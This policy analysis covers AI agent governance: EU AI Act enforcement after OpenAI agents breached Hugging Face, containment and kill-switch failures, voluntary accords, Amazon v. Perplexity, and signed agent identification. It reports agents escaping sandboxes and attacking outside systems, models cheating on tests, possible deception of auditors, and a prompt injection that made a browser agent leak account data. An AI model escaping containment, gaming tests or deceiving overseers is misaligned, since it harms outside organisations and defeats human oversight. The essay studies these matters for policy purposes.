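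By late November a spokesperson was openly describing the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an account from the news outlet Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents is especially useful because companies had mostly chosen for themselves which ones to disclose.

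On 4 December Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Those requests are the first step in its sequence of powers, and the only one it had publicly confirmed nearly five months after the breach.

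The Commission was slow compared with California, which restricted Waymo within a week of its November incidents. But California had a permit it could narrow and cars that were still entering construction zones, while the attack on Hugging Face was over before the Commission could enforce anything. A better criticism than slowness is that the Commission seems to have spent weeks on general questions that might not have produced the facts it later needed.

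In an open letter, three civil society groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies say about their models. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Questioning more than 30 companies while evaluating the most advanced models could easily occupy all of them. Fines also carry a political risk. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

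### Whether an internal test is exempt research

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority, because they happened during tests.

Their best argument comes from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. That exclusion may cover the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If it does, OpenAI had no Article 55 duties for the prototype, including the duty to report. The exclusion is also sensible, because a developer that had to satisfy the full Act before every experiment might run fewer tests of dangerous abilities, and regulators want it to run more.

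The best reply is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this duty, a company could still test a model's hacking ability, but it would have to consider what might happen if the sandbox failed.

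This argument may be unnecessary for part of the Hugging Face case, because a small share of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. If that model was already on the European market in July, OpenAI was not testing it before release, and the exemption would not cover that share of the breach.

The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world. But the Act treats real-world testing as a planned trial with a written testing plan, so an accidental escape fits the term poorly. Excluding accidental escapes would oddly give more duties to a company that planned a trial outside the laboratory than to one whose agents got out by mistake.

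The Commission would probably have a stronger case if it concentrated on the models both companies sell. It could ask whether OpenAI's risk assessment for GPT-5.6 Sol considered agents escaping from a test, and whether the company revised the assessment after the warnings in May and June. A case about the prototype alone would be much more likely to fail in court. OpenAI's decision to report the breach does not prove that it had to, because a company can file a report out of caution. The testing exclusions in California's law and the American federal bills raise similar doubts, so a European ruling could help legislators elsewhere.

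### Whether the harm must reach the EU

Neither company can avoid the Act just because it is American. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Whether the location of the harm matters depends on the duty involved.

Under Article 73, a report normally goes to the authority in the member state where the incident occurred, so an incident entirely outside the EU would have no obvious recipient. Article 55 requires reports to go to the AI Office and does not specify where the incident must occur. But the Act defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU market, which can come from the model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as public security.

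The Commission could fault a company's risk assessment even if all the victims were American, because a foreseeable effect is enough. An agent that can break into a server in Virginia can probably break into one in Frankfurt. It is less clear whether a company must report an incident that harmed nobody in Europe. A broad reading of the reporting duty would give the AI Office better warning, while a narrow one would spare companies from reporting events that other governments are already investigating.

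Evidence of harm in the EU would make either case easier, which is probably why the Commission asked where the incidents had affected the EU. According to the open letter, AI systems attacked European IT systems after their developers lost control of them. If the companies' replies confirm this, the Commission may never need to decide how far the Act applies outside Europe.

### Incidents involving several agents

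*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes a single system that fails once and causes harm directly. It gives the example of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit agreement. No algorithm had to malfunction for this to happen. It also describes a cyberattack in which a state-linked group divided the work into innocuous-looking tasks for Claude, each of which might have seemed too minor to report on its own.

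The text of the Act is more flexible than this criticism suggests. Its definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system "indirectly" leads to, and Article 73 requires a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, but the system need not be the only cause. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft guidance also counts "unexpected behaviors" as possible incidents or malfunctions. A provider could therefore have to report an agent that caused harm by reacting badly to another company's agent. The Claude attack involved a general-purpose model, so the Article 55 duty might apply to it even if Article 73 did not.

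The stronger version of the criticism is that a company may be unable to see the link between its system and the harm. Suppose one company's purchasing agent and another's pricing agent push each other into thousands of bad orders. Each company has only its own logs, which may show an agent following its instructions. Neither has good reason to think that its system caused the harm, so neither reports it, and the Act does not require them to compare records. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly find that the Act relies on clearly separated roles and fairly stable risks, which agents often lack.

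The Digital Omnibus may complicate this further. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own model will usually report to the AI Office, while one that builds on someone else's model will report to a national authority. Reports about two agents in the same incident could therefore go to different regulators. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, so it should eventually receive both reports. It would still have to recognise that they describe the same event.

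All the agents in the Hugging Face breach belonged to OpenAI, which had the logs and could reconstruct what they had done together, so the breach did not test this weakness. It matters more when agents from different companies meet on a shared website or marketplace. A modest improvement would be to add a question to the reporting form about which other AI systems were involved and who runs them, so that the AI Office could match the reports and ask each company for its logs.

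Fernández Ashman and colleagues also wanted a way for outsiders and whistleblowers to report incidents, because no single company may understand what happened. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has since opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, all for general-purpose models. These could help with incidents like the RubyGems one, which outside researchers uncovered before OpenAI filed any report.

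## Containment rules for testing and running agents

Containment rules are meant to keep an agent inside its permitted environment, or at least to limit what it can do outside, whereas reporting duties help only after an agent has left or nearly left. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI rebuilt much of its containment, and American officials began to discuss what to expect of every developer. By early December 2026 they had agreed on voluntary deadlines with six companies, but there was still no binding federal rule.

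### What a rule could require

| Requirement | What it limits | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | The systems an agent can reach | Whether any traffic leaves the test environment |
| Separation between agents | Agents pooling information or effort | Whether one agent can pass a message to another |
| Limited credentials | What an agent can open, change or buy | Which passwords and permissions each agent holds |
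| Logging | Doubt about what happened | Whether the records are complete and out of the agents' reach |
| Monitoring | The time before anyone notices a problem | How quickly staff notice a staged escape |
| A tested stop mechanism | The time an agent keeps running after an alert | The results of regular drills |
| Notice to affected third parties | Further harm to outsiders who don't know about an intrusion | When the developer found out and when it told them |

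Some of these requirements suit tests better than everyday use. A developer can cut an agent off from the internet during a test, but an agent that buys groceries has to reach the store's website. Limits on credentials matter more in everyday use. If Operator had been unable to spend more than $10 without approval, it could not have spent Fowler's $31 when the confirmation step failed. Replit's separation of development and customer databases is a similar limit.

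OpenAI has itself proposed a notice requirement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, the company's head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026) wants developers to give "prompt written notice" to an organisation if a model gets past its security controls during development or testing and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. The proposal sets no deadline in days. Hugging Face had detected the July attack itself, so notice would mainly have told it whose agents were responsible. A small organisation that had not noticed an intrusion would gain much more, because it could then change its passwords.

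### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already tried a small-scale pause before the breach became public. It disclosed on 20 July that it had withdrawn staff access to a model that kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, and had restored limited access after adding monitoring.

The pauses after the breach were larger. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI immediately barred frontier models in its research clusters from tasks that could run code or reach the internet. It later restored code execution with tighter restrictions. In August the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

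OpenAI in effect imposed capability-specific restrictions on itself, applying its strictest controls to Astra, the major model it was preparing, and to other work involving hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, many of these jobs had to wait until staff moved them to upgraded environments, with safety research first in the queue.

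The new controls partly failed. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the work took two and a half hours. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers.

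Most of the delay in September came after detection, so faster detection would have made little difference. OpenAI now has a central stop system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room fails, the models stop too, much as a drone pilot must land when the drone's identification signal fails.

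The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to decide whether to stop the agent. Under a rule that copied this figure, a company could debate an alert for two hours and still comply if it then stopped the agent within 35 seconds. It would be better to measure from the first alert. OpenAI has partly addressed the delay by stopping a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

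Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI uses three barriers: a sandbox that restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. It also has teams of its strongest models continually attack these barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists successful attacks on the virtual machines, the network boundary and the separation between tasks. OpenAI had just strengthened these barriers, so the successful attacks are a good argument for repeated tests.

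Containment matters less once a model leaves the research stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During internal deployment, employees who use a model for real work give it access to the internet and the company's messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and relies at that stage mostly on monitoring, automatic filters and the model's own alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend). A containment rule that covers only tests would therefore miss the stage at which an agent could do the most damage inside the company.

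These measures are expensive. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the new monitoring increases the computing power used during development by about 20%. A company that takes on this expense while its rivals do not will tend to fall behind, so even a reluctant developer has some reason to want a common rule.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

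Anthropic's intrusions had a simpler cause. Test environments had been connected to the internet by mistake. A stronger sandbox helps little if nobody checks that it is closed. The obvious requirement is to check before each run that the agents cannot reach outside addresses, and to repeat the check automatically while they work.

Anthropic searched its logs, notified the affected organisations and published an assessment, all of which dealt with past intrusions. Its clearest public commitments on future controls are those it has since made jointly with OpenAI and other developers.

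### The proposed language for the FRONTIER Act

Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add explicit containment guidelines to the FRONTIER Act. He said in August that the bill assumes developers will contain their models and encourages third parties to make sure they do, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). He was asking for advice on how to require containment by law rather than rely on companies to volunteer.

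Under *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a developer's safety plan aims for an acceptable level of "catastrophic risk mitigation", with the same high threshold for catastrophe as in the state laws. An assessor could therefore find a plan adequate even if it allowed occasional break-ins at other companies. Explicit containment language could require developers to keep agents out of other people's systems, regardless of how much damage a break-in causes.

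### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump published a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, prevent the models from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to systems, accept outside audits, and have a board committee review their progress.

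The accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on five deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

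Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The minimum standards are internal, so each of the six companies could adopt different ones. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the five dated commitments is to publish their findings.

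Opinions of the accord differ mainly on whether self-regulation can work at all. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step but one that leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord's dates at least make it easier to check than most pledges, since by February anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

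A second voluntary agreement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), is more specific about stopping a model. Developers committed to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face but not Google, Meta or the United States government.

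### What is enforceable

| Source | What it asks for | If a company fails |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own practices | Offline training, continual tests, a fast stop | OpenAI decides what to do |
| White House accord | Internal standards and an outside auditor | No penalty announced |
| Paris Declaration | A way to shut models down, including in training | No penalty stated |
| California's SB 53 | Following the company's own published safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
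| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Corrective measures or a fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | A risk plan, audits and possibly explicit containment rules | Up to $1 million a day |

California's law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a voluntary practice can become binding once the company includes it in the framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework to meet this requirement and the EU's Code of Practice, and noted that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Those extra practices may never become binding. The law also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because a commitment to "timely intervention" is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to a 35-second stop. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve companies' frameworks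 against 65 criteria, observe that new laws increasingly treat such documents as a way to hold companies to account.

Courts may also penalise failed containment under existing law. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face breach accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer access and fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If they win, developers will have a financial reason to contain their agents, although a judgment could take years and would leave them to work out how.

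### Prescribing methods or requiring proof

A containment rule can prescribe methods, such as training without internet access. Inspectors can easily check whether a developer uses these methods, and the developer knows in advance whether it complies. But an agent could escape even if the developer followed every instruction, and a fixed list of methods is hard to update as quickly as models improve.

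*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes containment rules that vary with the danger. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. The levels would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The agencies would have six months to publish them, which is a short time given that AI developers are still revising their own safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do inside banks.

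Alternatively, the law could set only the outcome, requiring that agents under test stay out of other people's systems and that the developer show before each run why it expects them to. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, supports something similar, arguing that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

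An outcome rule might therefore require proof that nobody knows how to provide. California's freeway ban on Waymo has a similar problem because there is no published test for lifting it.

The FAA sets simple limits for commercial drones and grants waivers to operators who can justify them. Containment rules for agents could work the same way. The default rules could require offline tests, limited credentials and regular drills in stopping the agent. A developer that needed live internet access for an experiment would have to show what safeguard would replace offline testing. Developers would need the most demanding proof only for the riskiest work, and routine tests could go ahead under rules that everyone understands.

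### Containment without detection

Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers responded to the summer's escapes by locking systems down, while their ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with what agents can do. The Hugging Face breach largely supports her, because OpenAI did not run its software for checking agents' reasoning during the tests involved. The September incident shows that detection alone is not enough, since OpenAI noticed the problem within minutes but took hours to stop it.

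Safeguards also become less effective as agents improve. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios that concentrating on secure test environments is a "losing battle" (Sabin 2026, *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*). She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they are as determined to cheat as OpenAI's were, will look for holes in whatever barriers they meet. She wants minimum standards for training models that are not motivated to cheat on tests. Monitoring may also become less effective. The European Commission has already asked companies about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

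Supporters of partial containment usually argue that it still limits the damage and gives people more time to respond. In July, OpenAI's agents spent days attacking another company. In September, after the first round of changes, a model gained a limited connection, and OpenAI's systems detected it within 15 minutes. The comparison is only weak evidence for the argument, because the two incidents involved different tasks and very different numbers of agents.

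Barriers also make detection easier. An agent with an open connection can contact an outside server without doing anything unusual, which may be why Anthropic found its intrusions only when it searched old logs. An agent in a closed environment has to probe or break the barrier first, and each attempt is a chance to catch the agent. This weakens the objection that containment is useless without detection, but only if someone is watching the barrier.

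Cotra's point about ageing seems right, and it affects how legislators should write a rule more than whether they should have one. A one-year certificate would be nearly worthless if a much stronger model arrived after three months. Developers should have to retest whenever they train a more capable model or give an existing one new tools. The time gained is valuable only if developers use it to make agents less inclined to escape.

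### How far outsiders can check

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) checked Anthropic's claim, made in its July risk report, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

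That reassurance is weaker than it appears, because limited capability is the one protection certain to shrink as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an auditor who saw only published material would probably have been too optimistic.

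Auditors need more than access to a company's records. When METR and Redwood studied the Hugging Face breach, they had six days at OpenAI to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning. They relied heavily on AI agents for the review, including one that had taken part in the attack. Sabin reports that METR and Redwood do not believe this agent deceived them but cannot confirm it. Auditors whom companies hire under the White House accord will face the same volume of material, and the accord sets a deadline only for hiring them.

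Containment is easier to audit than alignment. An auditor can test a stop mechanism by staging an escape without warning the staff on call, then timing how long they take to notice it and shut down the agent. Judging whether a model is trustworthy requires the auditor to interpret its reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading.

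## Identification of AI agents online

Containment keeps an agent away from other companies' systems, but an agent that shops or books travel has to visit their websites. Those sites often cannot tell it from a person using a browser. Identification would let the sites treat agents differently from people and find out who is responsible when something goes wrong.

An identifier might show that a visitor is an agent, which software it is, which company operates it, or whom it acts for. A site can have one of these facts without the others. When Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, Instacart knew whose account was paying but could not tell from the account that Fowler had asked only for a price. When Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, it knew which customers were logged in but not whether they or an agent were doing the shopping.

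### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Customers can ask the Assistant to find or buy something on Amazon, and it works through their own accounts. According to Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

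Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that Perplexity's agents could not use the store. According to allegations reported in PPC Land's *amazon sues perplexity over covert ai agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of deliberately hiding the agent, and Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying" that would block innovation (Insurance Journal, 2025).

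The argument about hiding concerned the user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to each site. Comet identified itself as Google's Chrome. Educated Guesswork's technical essay *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that smaller browsers such as Vivaldi and Brave also do this much of the time, because sites often disable features for browsers they do not recognise. That is a good defence of Comet as a browser but a weaker one for the Assistant, because Perplexity could have kept Chrome's name for ordinary browsing and added a marker only when the agent was active.

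Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Perplexity replied that it had never entered Amazon's computers, because the customer's browser fetched the pages and the customer's computer then sent screenshots to Perplexity. The company compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address at checkout.

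Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers directed each step, and that the shopping would stop without a connection to them. Educated Guesswork objects that this depends only on where Perplexity chose to run its model. A smaller model on the customer's own machine could shop without that connection, and Amazon would probably dislike it just as much.

The district court found the case close but ruled for Amazon on 9 March 2026, ordering Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon while the lawsuit continued (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026)). The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold that month and annulled it on 4 August.

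Judge Smith reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company. He considered the Assistant a tool, so someone else had to be responsible for the access. On the evidence so far, that was the customer. Sending instructions to the customer's browser did not by itself count as entering Amazon's servers. He also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

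Amazon's evidence of harm was thin as well. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, which the court found too abstract. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. The district court had counted the many hours Amazon's staff spent on tools to block Comet as a financial loss under the Act. The appeals court did not decide whether those hours counted. In *Hamidi*, California's highest court refused to treat similar staff time as harm to a computer system.

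Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

The ruling is narrow and does not give agents a right to enter a website, with or without identifying themselves. Judge Smith left open other claims, including torts, and cases in which a company controls its agent more directly. He also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for customers.

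*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the court assumed, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity, because that ruling applies only to the facts then before the court. No court appears to have ruled on the new complaint by early December.

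### Meta's Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords and payment methods without seeing them.

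Amazon's other statements suggest that it wants more than identification. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that shopping agents should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", much as a delivery app should respect a restaurant's decision. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta had refused. If Muse had identified itself on every page, Amazon would presumably still have blocked it, and would have found it easier to do so.

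### Web Bot Auth

A user-agent string is easy to fake because a program can send any name. Web Bot Auth is a proposed technical standard that would have programs identify themselves with a cryptographic signature instead. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group for it in October 2025. The group's charter, *Web Bot Auth*, covers search crawlers and web archivers as well as agents that act for a user.

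The method has four steps:

1. The operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a known web address.
2. The agent uses the private key to compute a signature for each request it sends.
3. The website obtains the public key and checks the signature.
4. The website decides what to do with the request under its own policy.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft (Meunier and Major, 2026), includes a sample request. Suppose its operator, at signer.example.com, runs a shopping agent that asks an online grocer for a page of egg prices. The request contains three extra lines. One gives the operator's address. Another lists what the signature covers (the grocer's web address and the operator's), an identifier for the key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire. The sample times, in seconds, are 1700000000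 and 1700011111, so the signature is valid for just over three hours. The last line is the signature, a string of characters computed from all of this with the private key.

The grocer fetches the operator's public keys, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature with the key that matches the identifier. An impostor could put the operator's address in a request but could not produce a valid signature without the private key. Copying the three lines into a request to a different shop would also fail, because the signature covers the grocer's address.

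The draft lets a website decide how to treat an agent after verifying its signature. A grocer, for example, might let the agent browse freely but ask the account holder to approve any purchase. It could also slow the agent down or refuse it entirely.

The basic signature covers the grocer's site but not the page or the order, so anyone who copied the request could reuse the signature on that site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that agents also sign the page address and include a random value that works only once. The signature does not cover the contents of an order unless the agent adds a digest, a short code calculated from those contents. A grocer would need the digest to prove that the agent had ordered one dozen eggs and not twelve dozen.

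A valid signature proves only that the sender holds a key published at a particular address. The operator of that address may be dishonest, and can abandon the address and start again under another. Meunier and Major accept this limitation because they designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests, according to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. The working group developing the standard for signing requests meant to submit its main specifications for approval by April 2026, but the August text was still a draft.

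### Showing for whom an agent acts

The IETF group has excluded user authentication from its work, so a site that wants to know whom an agent acts for needs another method. Researchers have proposed several.

Alan Chan and other researchers proposed in 2024 that each running instance of an AI system should be able to have its own ID, linked to information such as the system's developer, its certifications and any past incidents. One running copy of an agent can misbehave while thousands of others work properly, so an ID for each instance would let a site block or report the faulty one without penalising the rest.

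In 2025 Chan and a different group of colleagues described IDs as one part of a broader "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside the agents. This infrastructure would also include ways to tie an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company, to report incidents and to reverse harmful actions. An ID does little without these other systems, because a shop that identifies the agent behind a mistaken order still needs someone to contact and a way to cancel the order.

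Tobin South and colleagues, also in 2025, proposed handling delegation by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with" buttons. An agent would carry a credential for the user, another for itself, and a signed record of what the user has allowed it to do. If Fowler's record had permitted Operator to search for prices but not to buy, an Instacart server that checked the record would have refused the order that Operator placed without asking for confirmation.

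| What a site wants to know | User-agent string | Web Bot Auth signature | Delegation credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the visitor an agent? | Only if the software admits it | Yes, if the agent signs | Yes, if the agent presents one |
| Which software is it? | An unproven claim | Only if the operator gives each product its own address | Yes, if the issuer includes it |
| Which company operates it? | An unproven claim | Whoever controls the address, which may or may not be a known company | Yes, if the site trusts the issuer |
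| For whom does it act? | No | No | Yes, with the limits the user set |

NIST, the US standards agency, has begun work on both identity and delegation. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could adapt existing identity standards to AI agents, and its AI centre announced a wider initiative on agent standards. The concept paper concentrates on agents that companies use in their own systems, where the employer already controls access. This is an easier problem than handling a stranger's agent on a public website. NIST's guidance is voluntary, although government buyers and courts may treat it as a measure of reasonable practice.

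### Whether the law requires identification

No general law in the United States or the European Union appears to require an agent to identify itself to a website. The closest laws protect people from being misled. California's bot disclosure law applies to bots that deceive a person to sell something or influence a vote. The EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. An agent that silently fills in a checkout form would normally fall outside both laws, because a web server is not a person.

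Amazon's lawsuit supports this conclusion. A company with Amazon's legal resources would surely have cited a duty to identify AI agents if one existed, but Amazon had to rely on anti-hacking laws and its own Conditions of Use.

Those conditions create a private duty, and Amazon argues that they require agents to identify themselves openly. But the message it showed Muse's users referred to terms that "our customers have agreed" to, so the duty falls most clearly on customers. Amazon could close a customer's account over an agent's conduct, but it would be reluctant to do that to thousands of paying shoppers. Educated Guesswork suggests that this is why websites would rather hold the software company responsible.

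A legislature could fairly simply require operators to sign their agents' requests, much as the FAA requires drones to broadcast a signal. Defining an agent would be harder. A browser that fills in an address automatically should probably not count, and one that chooses and buys a product should, but many tools fall in between. Writing Web Bot Auth into law while its text is still changing would also be risky.

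### Objections to identification

One objection is that malicious agents will not sign their requests. Supporters of signing reply that sites can treat unsigned traffic with more caution once honest agents sign theirs. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, found that its software recognised Perplexity's undeclared crawlers as bots and that the crawlers failed its tests for automated visitors. Cloudflare sells this protection, so it has a reason to stress how well it works. But Amazon also managed to block Muse, which Amazon says had not identified itself.

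That reply works less well for agents than it did for drones. An unsigned web request doesn't stand out the way a drone that broadcasts no identification does, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. A site that treated all unsigned requests as suspicious would be treating nearly all its customers that way. It can sensibly be cautious only about unsigned visitors that also behave like software, which requires detecting bots, an old problem that the IETF group has left out of its work.

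A more immediate concern is that sites will use identification to shut out competitors. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and it sells prominent placements in its search results that a shopping agent can ignore. It has also disallowed OpenAI's crawlers, including ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages for ChatGPT and identifies itself by name (Modern Retail (2025)). When Cloudflare tested ChatGPT-User on sites that had disallowed it, the crawler stopped fetching pages. An agent that identifies itself and complies with a site's rules can therefore lose access that a disguised agent keeps, at least until the site detects it.

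Amazon has legitimate reasons for caution. Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that hidden instructions on a Reddit page could make Comet expose its user's Perplexity account and email. A site that knows an agent is present can watch for signs of such an attack. But security concerns do not explain a refusal to admit any outside agent on any terms.

Legally requiring agents to identify themselves would strengthen websites' power to block them unless the law also limited that power. Drone pilots who broadcast their position may fly in places where other pilots may not, so they benefit from complying. Lawmakers could similarly reward identification by requiring large online stores to admit identified agents that act for an account holder, unless the store had a specific security reason to refuse. Amazon would object that a shop should be free to choose its partners. That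 argument is persuasive for a small retailer, which may lack the staff to deal with thousands of agents, but less so for a dominant one.

Infrastructure companies could also become gatekeepers. Employees of Cloudflare and Google wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, which lets a site have a company that handles its traffic check signatures. The design is fairly open, since anyone with a web address can publish a key without registering or asking each site for permission. But a valid signature from an unknown developer gives a site no reason to trust the agent. Small sites will probably rely on lists of trusted agents compiled by a few large companies, and a new developer left off those lists would have trouble reaching much of the web.

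Under its charter, the IETF group must avoid such bottlenecks and consider the effect on the web's openness, though it cannot control which signers a site accepts. Journalists and researchers who collect data with automated tools could suffer too. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a warning, in a brief filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, that Amazon's interpretation of the anti-hacking laws would discourage their work. A duty to identify would be milder than criminal liability, but companies would still learn that someone was investigating them.

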